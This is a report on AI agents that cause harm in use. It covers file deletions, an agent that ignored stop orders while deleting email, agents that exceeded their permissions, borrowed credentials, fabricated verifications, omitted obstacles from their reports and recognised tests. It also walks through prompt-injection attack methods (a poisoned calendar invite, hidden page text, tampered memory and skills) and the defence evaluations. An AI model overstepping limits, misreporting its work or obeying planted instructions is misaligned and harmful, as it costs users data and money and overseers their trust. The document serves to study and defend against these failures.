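| July, Shumer, GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly all files on a Mac | no recovery reported; OpenAI's president offered help | user; OpenAI confirmed this type of fault |
| July, Kudish, GPT-5.6 Sol | files in the home folder | recovered from backups | user |
| August, backup task, Claude Opus 5 | a Windows profile folder | unknown | user |
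| August, Guillemot, Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 GB in the home folder | most of it | user |
| September, options data, Claude Code | 48,218 working files | unknown | user, in a Reddit post no longer online |
| October, Cook, Claude Opus 5.5 | the C: drive | 98%, from a nightly backup | user; Anthropic replied but didn't confirm the cause |
| October, competition analysis, Claude Code | 116 GB | some projects, from GitHub | user |
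| November, Baude, Claude | a syllabus and a year of notes | the files, from Dropbox | user |

Most of these accounts come from a single person, sometimes with screenshots or logs. The September story is the most detailed, but TechRadar's "Do not let programs run commands on your machine" rightly reports it as an allegation. Still, programmers have made all of these technical errors by hand for decades, so there is little reason to doubt that agents make them too.

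In cases where the source of the recovered files is known, that source was a copy the agent couldn't reach, and not every user has one. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reports losing family photographs and financial records that weren't in the cloud. The user also claims that Antigravity's default settings let the command run without supervision. If so, the case is more worrying than those where someone had switched off a safeguard. Checking this claim would require Google's own account of the event.

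### OpenAI's destructive-actions test

OpenAI tests its models for a related failure, overwriting a user's work while doing a task. The GPT-5.6 card describes an evaluation in which testers plant a user's changes and data in the model's working environment, then check whether the model can finish its task without overwriting them. One score measures only whether the model avoids overwriting them, and the other also requires it to complete the task correctly.

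| Model (higher scores are better) | Avoidance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

A model could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so the combined score is a useful addition. OpenAI describes Sol as matching GPT-5.5 on the combined score, but that score counts destructive and harmless failures equally. If the scores are shares of test runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs, against 12% for GPT-5.5, and left the data alone but failed the task in 39%, against 44% for GPT-5.5. Sol's result is worse for users, who can repeat an unfinished task but may not be able to restore an overwritten file.

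The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 may also come partly from a change in prompts. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution. For GPT-5.6, it removed these prompts and relied on training so that the model could work more independently. The card doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error beside the scores, so part of the drop could also be chance.

These figures don't measure the risk of losing a file in normal use. The testers planted the data to make the task hard, which should push the failure rate up. But the test covers only overwriting a user's changes during a task, and a model could do well on it and still delete a home folder because of a bad variable. Luna, the cheapest model, overwrote data in 27% of runs, on the same reading of the scores. That result matters for ordinary users because they may well choose the cheapest model.

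OpenAI had already included a section on data-destructive actions in its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, before GPT-5.6. It reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra was "significantly less likely" than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings. Tenten, a developer site, reports that unintended behaviour in an internal OpenAI test of computer use fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With auto-review switched on, the figures were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

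That is a large improvement, if the second-hand figures are right. But the 2.4% can't be compared with Sol's 17% on overwriting, because it comes from a different test and covers unintended behaviour, a broader category than lost files.

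## How an agent loses, ignores or exceeds its instructions

In the home-folder deletions, a command removed files that were not its intended target. An agent can also take an action that works as intended, but after the user told it to wait or without the user's authorisation. The best-known example is what happened to Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue's job at Meta is to make AI systems do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and gave it orders by chat from her phone. Her posts on X and a screenshot, both of which Willison (2026) reproduces, account for most of this sequence:

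1. Yue tried the agent on a "toy" inbox, where mistakes would cost little. It worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.
2. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".
3. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Yue says that her instruction got lost in the process.
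4. The agent started deleting. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on issuing commands. It labelled one of them a "nuclear option", which would trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its keep list.
5. Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there.
6. She asked the agent what had happened. It apologised and promised to save her request as a permanent rule, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports.

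The number of emails the agent deleted is less certain. TechBriefly puts it at more than 200, but the posts that Willison quotes contain no number, and the incident databases differ on whether the agent deleted any.

Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it is plausible because OpenClaw compacts long conversations automatically. But CoClaw, an unofficial site about the agent, points out that what happened in her session can't be confirmed from the program's documentation. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts. Yue asked it to check this inbox "too", so another possibility is that the model carried over the permission from those accounts, even if it still had the instruction to wait.

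The agent later acknowledged that it had "violated" Yue's instructions, but she had just complained that it had ignored her order, so the acknowledgment could have been based on her complaint rather than on the original order.

Compaction also can't explain why the stop messages failed. She sent them during the deletion, so an earlier summary could not have dropped them. The agent therefore failed twice, and a fix for the first failure might not have helped with the second.

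Yue called it a rookie mistake, but that puts too little blame on the product, since she tried the agent on unimportant mail first, as a careful person would. The case is also more relevant to ordinary users than most, because it involved email rather than code. Other agents can also act on a user's email. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude can now write and send email without the user's approval, if the user allows it.

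### How a summary loses an instruction

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an invented example, an inbox holds 1,500 messages of 400 tokens each (about 300 English words), and the model's context window is 200,000 tokens. Yue's inbox may have been quite different.

The messages come to 1,500 × 400 = 600,000 tokens, three times what the window can hold. If each summary takes up 10,000 tokens, the harness has to compact the session after about messages 500, 975 and 1,450. The user gave the instruction before message 1, so all three summaries have to include it.

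If each summary independently has a 90% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%. In more than a quarter of such sessions, the agent would finish the inbox without the instruction to wait. Later summaries can't restore it, because the harness makes each one from the previous summary and the text that came after.

A test inbox with 100 messages of the same length would take up 40,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. That would never trigger compaction, so even a month of perfect daily runs wouldn't show the user how the agent handles it.

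The 90% figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If each summary keeps the instruction 99% of the time, the instruction survives three summaries 97% of the time, but at 50% it survives only 12.5% of the time. The number of summaries is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly the context window fills. A harness can save a lot of space by fetching only the sender and subject of each message, but the model's own text and the results of its commands also take up space.

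A summary can also keep the task and drop a restriction on it. For example, "The user wants old mail archived or deleted" describes what Yue asked for but omits the instruction to wait. The model needs the task to continue, whereas a restriction can look like a minor detail until it applies. The agent's mention of a keep list is consistent with this kind of loss, because it suggests that the agent still had its sorting decisions when it began deleting.

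### What a memory file fixes

OpenClaw's saved notes include a file, MEMORY.md, that survives compaction. If Yue's order had been in that file, the model would probably have had it throughout. According to TechBriefly, the agent saved a rule after the deletions against bulk email operations without explicit approval.

Writing the rule down keeps the agent from forgetting it, but the agent can still disobey it, as the Codex agent that deleted a user's photos did. The new OpenClaw rule is also narrow. It covers only bulk operations on email, so it doesn't protect a folder of photos, and a model could decide that deleting messages one at a time isn't a bulk operation.

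The user also has to know which instructions belong in the file. People give instructions in the chat because that is where they talk to the agent, and most have no reason to suspect that the agent may lose an instruction within an hour unless it is also in the file.

Commenters suggested other remedies to Yue, such as a larger context window. This only postpones the problem, because an agent that runs for weeks will eventually fill any window. In the example, a window of one million tokens would hold the whole inbox, so the instruction would not be lost.

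### Why the stop control must sit outside the conversation

A stop message in the chat only adds text to the model's input. The harness can't deliver that text until it next calls the model, and some harnesses may hold new messages until the current task is finished. The model must then act on the message, even though its input may also include a summary that tells it to clear out old mail. A single tool call can also start a loop that deletes thousands of emails, and the model receives no input while that loop runs.

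A proper stop control acts on the harness. It ends the loop whatever the model's next answer would have been.

Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", Tom's Hardware reports. Her messages contained the word, but always with other words around it. If the harness recognises only the bare word, it would have passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary conversation. That is a guess, but it would explain why the order had no effect. Requiring the bare word would be bad design, because somebody whose mail is disappearing can't be expected to remember the exact command.

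The stop control has to end any programs the agent has started, as well as the agent's own loop. The 116 GB deletion in October may have carried on after the user stopped the task because the agent had already started another program. For a proactive agent, the control also has to cancel the next scheduled start. It should work from any device the user gives orders from. Yue could give the agent work from her phone, but she had to be at the Mac to stop it.

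AI companies have built stop controls of this kind for their own use. OpenAI's monitor for its GPT-6 Astra model inspects the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end its work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page.

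Such monitors can be slow. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The deletion that followed 614 links out of a test folder took less than two minutes. A stop control limits the damage from an agent that works slowly, such as one going through an inbox, but it can't do much about a single fast command.

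### OpenAI's replay of its own sessions

Yue had told the agent to wait, but when an agent overreaches, the user often hasn't forbidden the action, because it didn't occur to them that the agent might take it.

OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing GPT-5.6. Its method, which it calls deployment simulation, starts from records of its employees' coding sessions.

1. The researchers took sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.5 or an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off the last turn.
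2. They had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same point.
3. Another model played the part of the computer. It had the code as it stood at the time and a record of earlier tool calls and results, so it could return realistic answers without anything being deleted.
4. A monitor read what each model did, including its written reasoning, and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Most of the misbehaviour was mild, such as overstating how certain a result was. Level 3 covers actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval, switching off monitoring and uploading private data to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI saw none from Sol.

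In simulated sessions, Sol took level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol, which is good evidence that the simulation alone didn't cause the increase. OpenAI also tested how realistic the simulation was by asking a model to pick the real session out of a pair. The model picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

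The absolute rates were low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later and larger replay in which Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, or about one for every 740 tasks.

OpenAI published three summaries of what its monitor caught Sol doing in internal use:

- **Other machines deleted.** A user allowed Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, ended the programs running there and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.
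- **Passwords borrowed.** A job on a remote computer couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders for stored access tokens, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had said nothing about moving tokens between machines.
- **A check that never happened.** Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although according to the monitor it knew otherwise. When the user challenged this, Sol found that the script had simply been given the expected answer.

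The mistake that led to the deleted machines could also happen on a home computer. If a user tells the agent to delete the folders "Scans 1" to "Scans 3" and the agent doesn't find them, it might delete "Scans 5" to "Scans 7" because they look similar.

OpenAI warns against reading the results as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work differs from that of its employees. OpenAI's staff often run models at the highest reasoning effort, where the model works longest on a problem, and OpenAI suspects that this accounts for part of the increase. A person who keeps the default settings may see less overreach. But software engineers tend to know what they are authorising, and they keep old versions of their work, so an ordinary user could see fewer such actions and still lose more.

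### Allowed unless forbidden

OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to the model pushing too hard to finish the task and interpreting instructions too permissively, treating an action as allowed unless someone has "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited" it.

People normally take a permission to cover only what it names. A neighbour who may borrow the ladder doesn't conclude that he may also take the drill. Under the permissive reading, the list "1, 2 and 3" doesn't exclude machine 5, so the user would have to forbid every other machine by name.

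Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, fit this diagnosis. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

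That is encouraging, but it helps only with actions the user thinks of in advance. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, in some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. These runs were hacking exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards off, and Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. The rates of this behavior therefore don't transfer to an agent working in someone's Documents folder, though the way of reasoning might.

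In the same tests, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. This is a risk with proactive agents that work unattended, because a question asked at night will usually get no answer from a person. Asking protects the user only if the harness treats the lack of a human answer as a refusal.

Training models to stop and ask more often would sometimes frustrate users. An agent that gives up at the first file it can't open is useless for sorting a folder. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 evaluations counts an unnecessary request for confirmation as a way of avoiding the task. OpenAI also found that instructions telling Sol to keep going could make the overreach more pronounced.

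People want an agent to keep trying when something is broken and to stop when somebody has decided that it shouldn't go further, but both situations can produce the same error message. "Access denied" may mean that a setting is wrong, or that the owner of the folder wants it left alone. An engineer would often know which, or know whom to ask, but the model has only the message and whatever the conversation says about the folder.

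OpenAI has since written the distinction into its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The November 2026 version discusses following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and the model should check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Users can also override that version's rule about controlling side effects. The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, so whether a model meets them still has to be measured.

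### Measurements since GPT-5.6

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's tests of overreach.

| OpenAI's test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed internal tasks, flags at level 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Replayed internal tasks, flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
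| Simulated office work, unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The top row compares 73 flags with 34. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Even at these "very low" rates per task, someone who gives an agent ten tasks a day could expect about five level-3 actions a year with Sol and two with Astra. These estimates are rough because they ignore OpenAI's warning about outside users.

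Office work is closest to what ordinary users do. The tests used email, messaging, browsing and similar programs, with deliberately vague instructions and confusingly similar items, so the failure rates should be higher than in daily use. The last row applies to most people, because OpenAI gives the model those instructions by default. In that setup, neither model destroyed data, but unauthorised transactions still occurred, at rates of 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

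*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the largest gains came in tests resembling a recent scandal in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It puts the improvement in more realistic settings at only two to three times. The last row of the table supports this estimate, though cutting harmful outcomes by more than half is still worthwhile.

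Astra did worse than Sol on some measures. It searched for passwords and tokens more often in the replayed tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. Such overreach can do harm long after the task is finished, because the permissions stay in place. Eastern Eye also reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

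Astra may also have behaved well because it recognized the test. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. But this would not exclude tasks where a model recognized the test without mentioning it.

RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises a December article in which OpenAI acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's article also cites a finding that the models reasoning most about how they will be graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. If that holds up, some of the test results are too pessimistic.

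Cheaper models may not share Astra's gains. GPT-6 Sol, which came out later in September, had 42 flags at level 3 or above in 50,319 tasks, against 66 for its predecessor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. OpenAI describes Sol's improvement in obeying warnings as modest.

OpenAI has also tested what happens when one agent works through many tasks in a row. At the end of September it launched "dots", proactive agents that run on Astra. In the test, a dot received a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one. Its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the new limits from records and context. It overstepped them in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten.

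This resembles the arithmetic of the three summaries. If 91.4% of samples stay within bounds over five tasks and the risk per task is constant, 83.5% (0.914 × 0.914) would stay within bounds over ten. That predicts violations in 16.5% of samples, a little below the 19.7% that OpenAI observed. None of the violations was severe. Typically, an agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one. In a separate test, dots passed all 17 cases where somebody explicitly changed their permissions partway through. Users of a long-running agent should therefore state new limits outright, since the agent seems to handle a stated change much better than an implied one.

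Dots work on their own computers in the cloud, so a mistake would mostly affect the user's connected accounts. An agent on the user's machine could make the same mistake with the user's files.

A newer model isn't always better at keeping to its instructions. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

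Jain also said that the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is done. The model was therefore both more persistent and more prone to overreach, as one would expect from OpenAI's diagnosis of GPT-5.6. OpenAI deserves credit for holding it back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep using the same base model for later versions and will try to correct the behaviour with further training.

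### Reports of work that wasn't done

The other reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was that it didn't accurately report what it had and hadn't done. Sol's invented verification is another example of this problem, as are the agents' false accounts in 11% of the public reports of file damage. A false report makes any other failure worse, because the user has no reason to look for the damage while it can still be undone.

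In replayed ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented its finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in coding work inside OpenAI, staff saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. Long coding tasks give a model more chances to fail and more reason to hide what it failed to do, so the ChatGPT figure is probably weak evidence about desktop agents.

One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, with the search tool broken, and checks whether the final answer mentions the problem. In an updated version of the test, Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of runs and Astra in 1.6%. On coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to elicit false claims, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage this behaviour in its products, so the 77.8% figure is not an estimate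 of how often Sol's users will get a false report.

The latest models have lost some of that gain. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work, according to OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

An omission is harder to catch than a lie. Suppose the agent sorting the 214 files in Downloads can't open 14 of them and writes, "I have sorted 200 files into folders." This is true, but a user who doesn't remember the original number will assume the job is finished and may delete the remaining files.

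## When an outsider steers the agent

In a prompt injection, an outsider steers the agent by planting instructions in text it reads, such as an email, a web page or a downloaded PDF. The agent already has the user's rights on the computer, so the outsider doesn't need a virus or a break-in.

### Instructions and data in one text

An ordinary program keeps its code separate from the data it processes, so a spreadsheet program won't delete files just because a cell contains the words "delete all files". Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) explains that language models lack this separation because they receive the user's request and the material it concerns as one text.

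Harnesses label which text came from the user and which from a file, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the model learned this priority from examples, and nothing in the computer enforces it. The labels are text too, so an attacker can imitate them. In their survey of OpenClaw's security, Wang and colleagues list this imitation as a separate kind of attack.

A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a file. If a user asks the agent to fill in a form according to the attached guidance, the user wants it to follow that guidance. The model must therefore work out which instructions are part of the user's task, and an attacker tries to write text that appears to be part of it.

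Researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to Manus, an agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Manus told its owner that it had found something malicious, but according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the agent had already started to follow the instructions when a separate security mechanism interrupted it. Salt Labs then disguised the instructions, and Manus ran the researchers' code before it warned anybody. The code was harmless, and that particular technique no longer works.

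OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection, like scams, will probably never disappear completely, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning.

### What a thief needs

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and has a way to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that sorts the Downloads folder without an internet connection may read a hostile PDF, but it can't send the user's tax returns anywhere.

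An agent that can't send email can usually still send data by opening a web page, because the request passes information to whoever runs the site.

A mailbox alone meets all three conditions, because it holds private messages, receives mail from strangers and can send mail. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, 36% of consumers (presumably of those who use agents) had given an agent access to their email, 33% to a browser and 29% to cloud storage. Only 20% had connected financial accounts, but a mailbox often contains messages from banks.

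An attacker needs less to destroy files than to steal them, because the files don't have to leave the computer. An agent that reads the hostile text and has permission to delete files is enough, so cutting off its internet access doesn't prevent the deletion.

### The Comet calendar invitation

Outsiders most often steer an agent through content it reads as part of its work. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison reviews a series of attacks on AI products from August 2025 and points out that every one began by exposing the system to untrusted content.

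Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how the security firm's researchers used a calendar invitation to turn Perplexity's agentic browser, Comet, against its user. The invitation looked normal but also contained text meant for the agent. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed that text to an outside website and then to the files on the user's computer. It opened a file of made-up passwords and sent the contents to the researchers' site. Comet displayed a warning after the data had gone in one version of the attack and no warning in another.

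| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 21 November | Bugcrowd, which handles such reports, raises its severity to the top level |
| 4 December | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
| 17 December | The two companies meet to discuss possible repairs |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix |
| 27 January | Zenity finds that the fix stops the original attack but that a variant gets around it |
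| 11 February | Perplexity issues a second fix |
| 13 February | Zenity confirms that the second fix works |

The attack that Zenity demonstrated no longer works. The fix took 114 days from the first report, and Zenity delayed publication to allow time for it. Zenity is a security firm and benefits from alarming findings, but it says Perplexity reproduced the attack and rated it critical.

Perplexity's main fix was to change the browser's code so that the agent can't open local files, whatever it has read, although the user still can. This is much more reliable than warning the model, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a hostile invitation. But a desktop agent can't use the same fix, since its job requires opening local files.

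The fix to Comet also leaves the agent able to reach the user's online accounts. In August 2026, Zenity reported more than 20 further problems in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. In one demonstration, a user asked OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the page led the agent to message all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, which completed it. Zenity had told OpenAI of its findings in January, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas's protections.

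None of this gives the user much to notice. Anthropic has advised users of its office agent Cowork to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection, but VentureBeat quotes Willison as saying that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. That seems right, since someone who accepts a meeting has no reason to search the invitation for text aimed at a machine. With a proactive agent, nobody may be watching. Android Authority's reporter, for example, compromised his own test computer through an OpenClaw agent that he had scheduled to summarise new email every five minutes. The agent used a local model, which may have been easier to fool than the large commercial ones.

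Most of these cases are demonstrations, but criminals have started to try the method. The security company Zscaler documented two live campaigns against coding agents in July 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax. One campaign used a fake website for a programming library to plant payment instructions. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested paid the attacker.

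### Skills and saved memory

A malicious skill reaches the agent because the user installs it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoRedClaw* that some skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, have disguised password theft and malware installation as routine set-up steps. The firm Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills there. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability, meaning a weakness that somebody could exploit. Many of those skills are probably careless rather than malicious.

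The model may refuse what it reads in a skill's text, but it often runs the skill's programs without reading them.

The third route is the agent's saved memory, which can carry a planted instruction into later sessions. Suppose a web page gets the agent to save a note that the user's accountant has a new email address, which is actually the attacker's. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to send the accountant the tax papers. The request is genuine and the agent is no longer reading the web page, but it sends the papers to the attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that one of them used altered memory.

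### An OpenClaw agent with altered files

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested what an OpenClaw agent does once someone has altered the files it keeps between sessions. They sort this persistent state into three kinds:

- *Capability* is what the agent can do, meaning its skills. In one test, a skill looked up internet addresses as promised while its program deleted the agent's working folder.
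- *Identity* covers the agent's character, its rules and its profile of the owner. The researchers added an address of their own to the profile as the owner's "backup location", and the agent later uploaded passwords to it.
- *Knowledge* is what the agent has learned, mainly its memory file. A false note about regular refunds led the agent to issue refunds without asking.

The agent ran on a Mac mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files. The researchers owned all the accounts and kept Stripe in test mode, so no money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, half of them leaks of private data and half irreversible actions such as deleting email. They tested each model on 88 cases, 12 with nothing altered and 76 with one kind of state altered. They ran the whole set five times. They altered the state in one session and made the request that set off the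 harm in another, except in cases that planted the false information in the current conversation. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Nothing altered | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
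| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Opus 4.6 resisted best, taking the harmful action in 6 of its 60 runs with nothing altered, but altered state at least tripled that rate. Its results with skills show that a more careful model helps only with the material it reads. The attack worked in 3.3% of runs when the malicious part was text, and in every run when it was inside a program.

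Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 saved every false note to memory, Gemini saved 98.3% of them and Opus 75%. But the researchers sent these notes to the agent as messages, much as its owner would. Li and colleagues object that this assumes a very powerful attacker, since an agent has little reason to refuse when its own user asks it to remember something. The objection is a good one, because someone who can already message the agent as its owner could ask for the tax returns directly. The researchers also wrote the later requests, so the rates for those requests apply to a user who happens to ask for something that fits the planted note.

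Li and colleagues tested a harder attack, in which the attacker could write only to places the agent would come across in its work, such as web pages, emails and files. In separate tests, OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 65.7% of cases and acted on malicious content already in its files in 69.2%, averaged over four models.

These rates are also too high to use as a forecast, because the researchers kept only cases where the attack had already worked once on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before this selection, 20.1% of their generated cases succeeded at the first step and 46.1% at the second. If the steps were independent, both would succeed about 9% of the time (0.201 × 0.461). That estimate is rough, because the two steps used different cases and some failures came from faulty test cases, but 9% is still high for an agent that reads strangers' text all day.

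The harness made a large difference. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 62.0% of cases and Claude Code in 26.7%. When the content was already saved, OpenClaw acted on it in 69.3% of cases and Claude Code in 21.7%. Claude Code also completed fewer of the users' legitimate tasks, so part of its safety may come from doing less. The gap supports the suspicion that results from Claude Code make personal agents look safer than they are. The same isn't true of coding agents in general, since Codex with GPT-5.4 failed in 65% of cases at both steps.

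### Defences that the researchers tried

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that did worst overall when its state had been altered. They added safety facts to its memory (for example, that refunds are irreversible), safety rules to its identity files, or a security skill with a checklist to follow before each action.

| Defence | Nothing altered | Capability altered | Identity altered | Knowledge altered |
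|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 76.9% | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 75.4% | 49.2% | 55.0% |
| Security skill | 1.7% | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The checklist was the most effective defence, but installing it had little effect unless the harness also loaded it at the start of the session. No defence did much against malicious skills, since the model can't apply a checklist to a program it doesn't read.

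The researchers also told the agent to be cautious about changing its own memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, and the share of legitimate changes fell from 100% to about 6%. An owner who is present could still approve the legitimate changes, so Wang, Tu and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the agent can't be both safe and able to learn. But the owner would have to answer more questions, and could approve a malicious change by mistake.

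### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

All these OpenClaw results come from models that their makers have since replaced. Newer models did far better in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The firm used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each of which could have led to irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of private data. It ran each scenario 10 times, so each set-up faced 720 attempts.

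| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 720 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 for each model | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 42 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 137 | 19.03% |

In Codex, having a second model review the agent's actions cut successful attacks on Sol by more than two thirds. The test is much weaker evidence about auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no extra safeguard. That would be 2 in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

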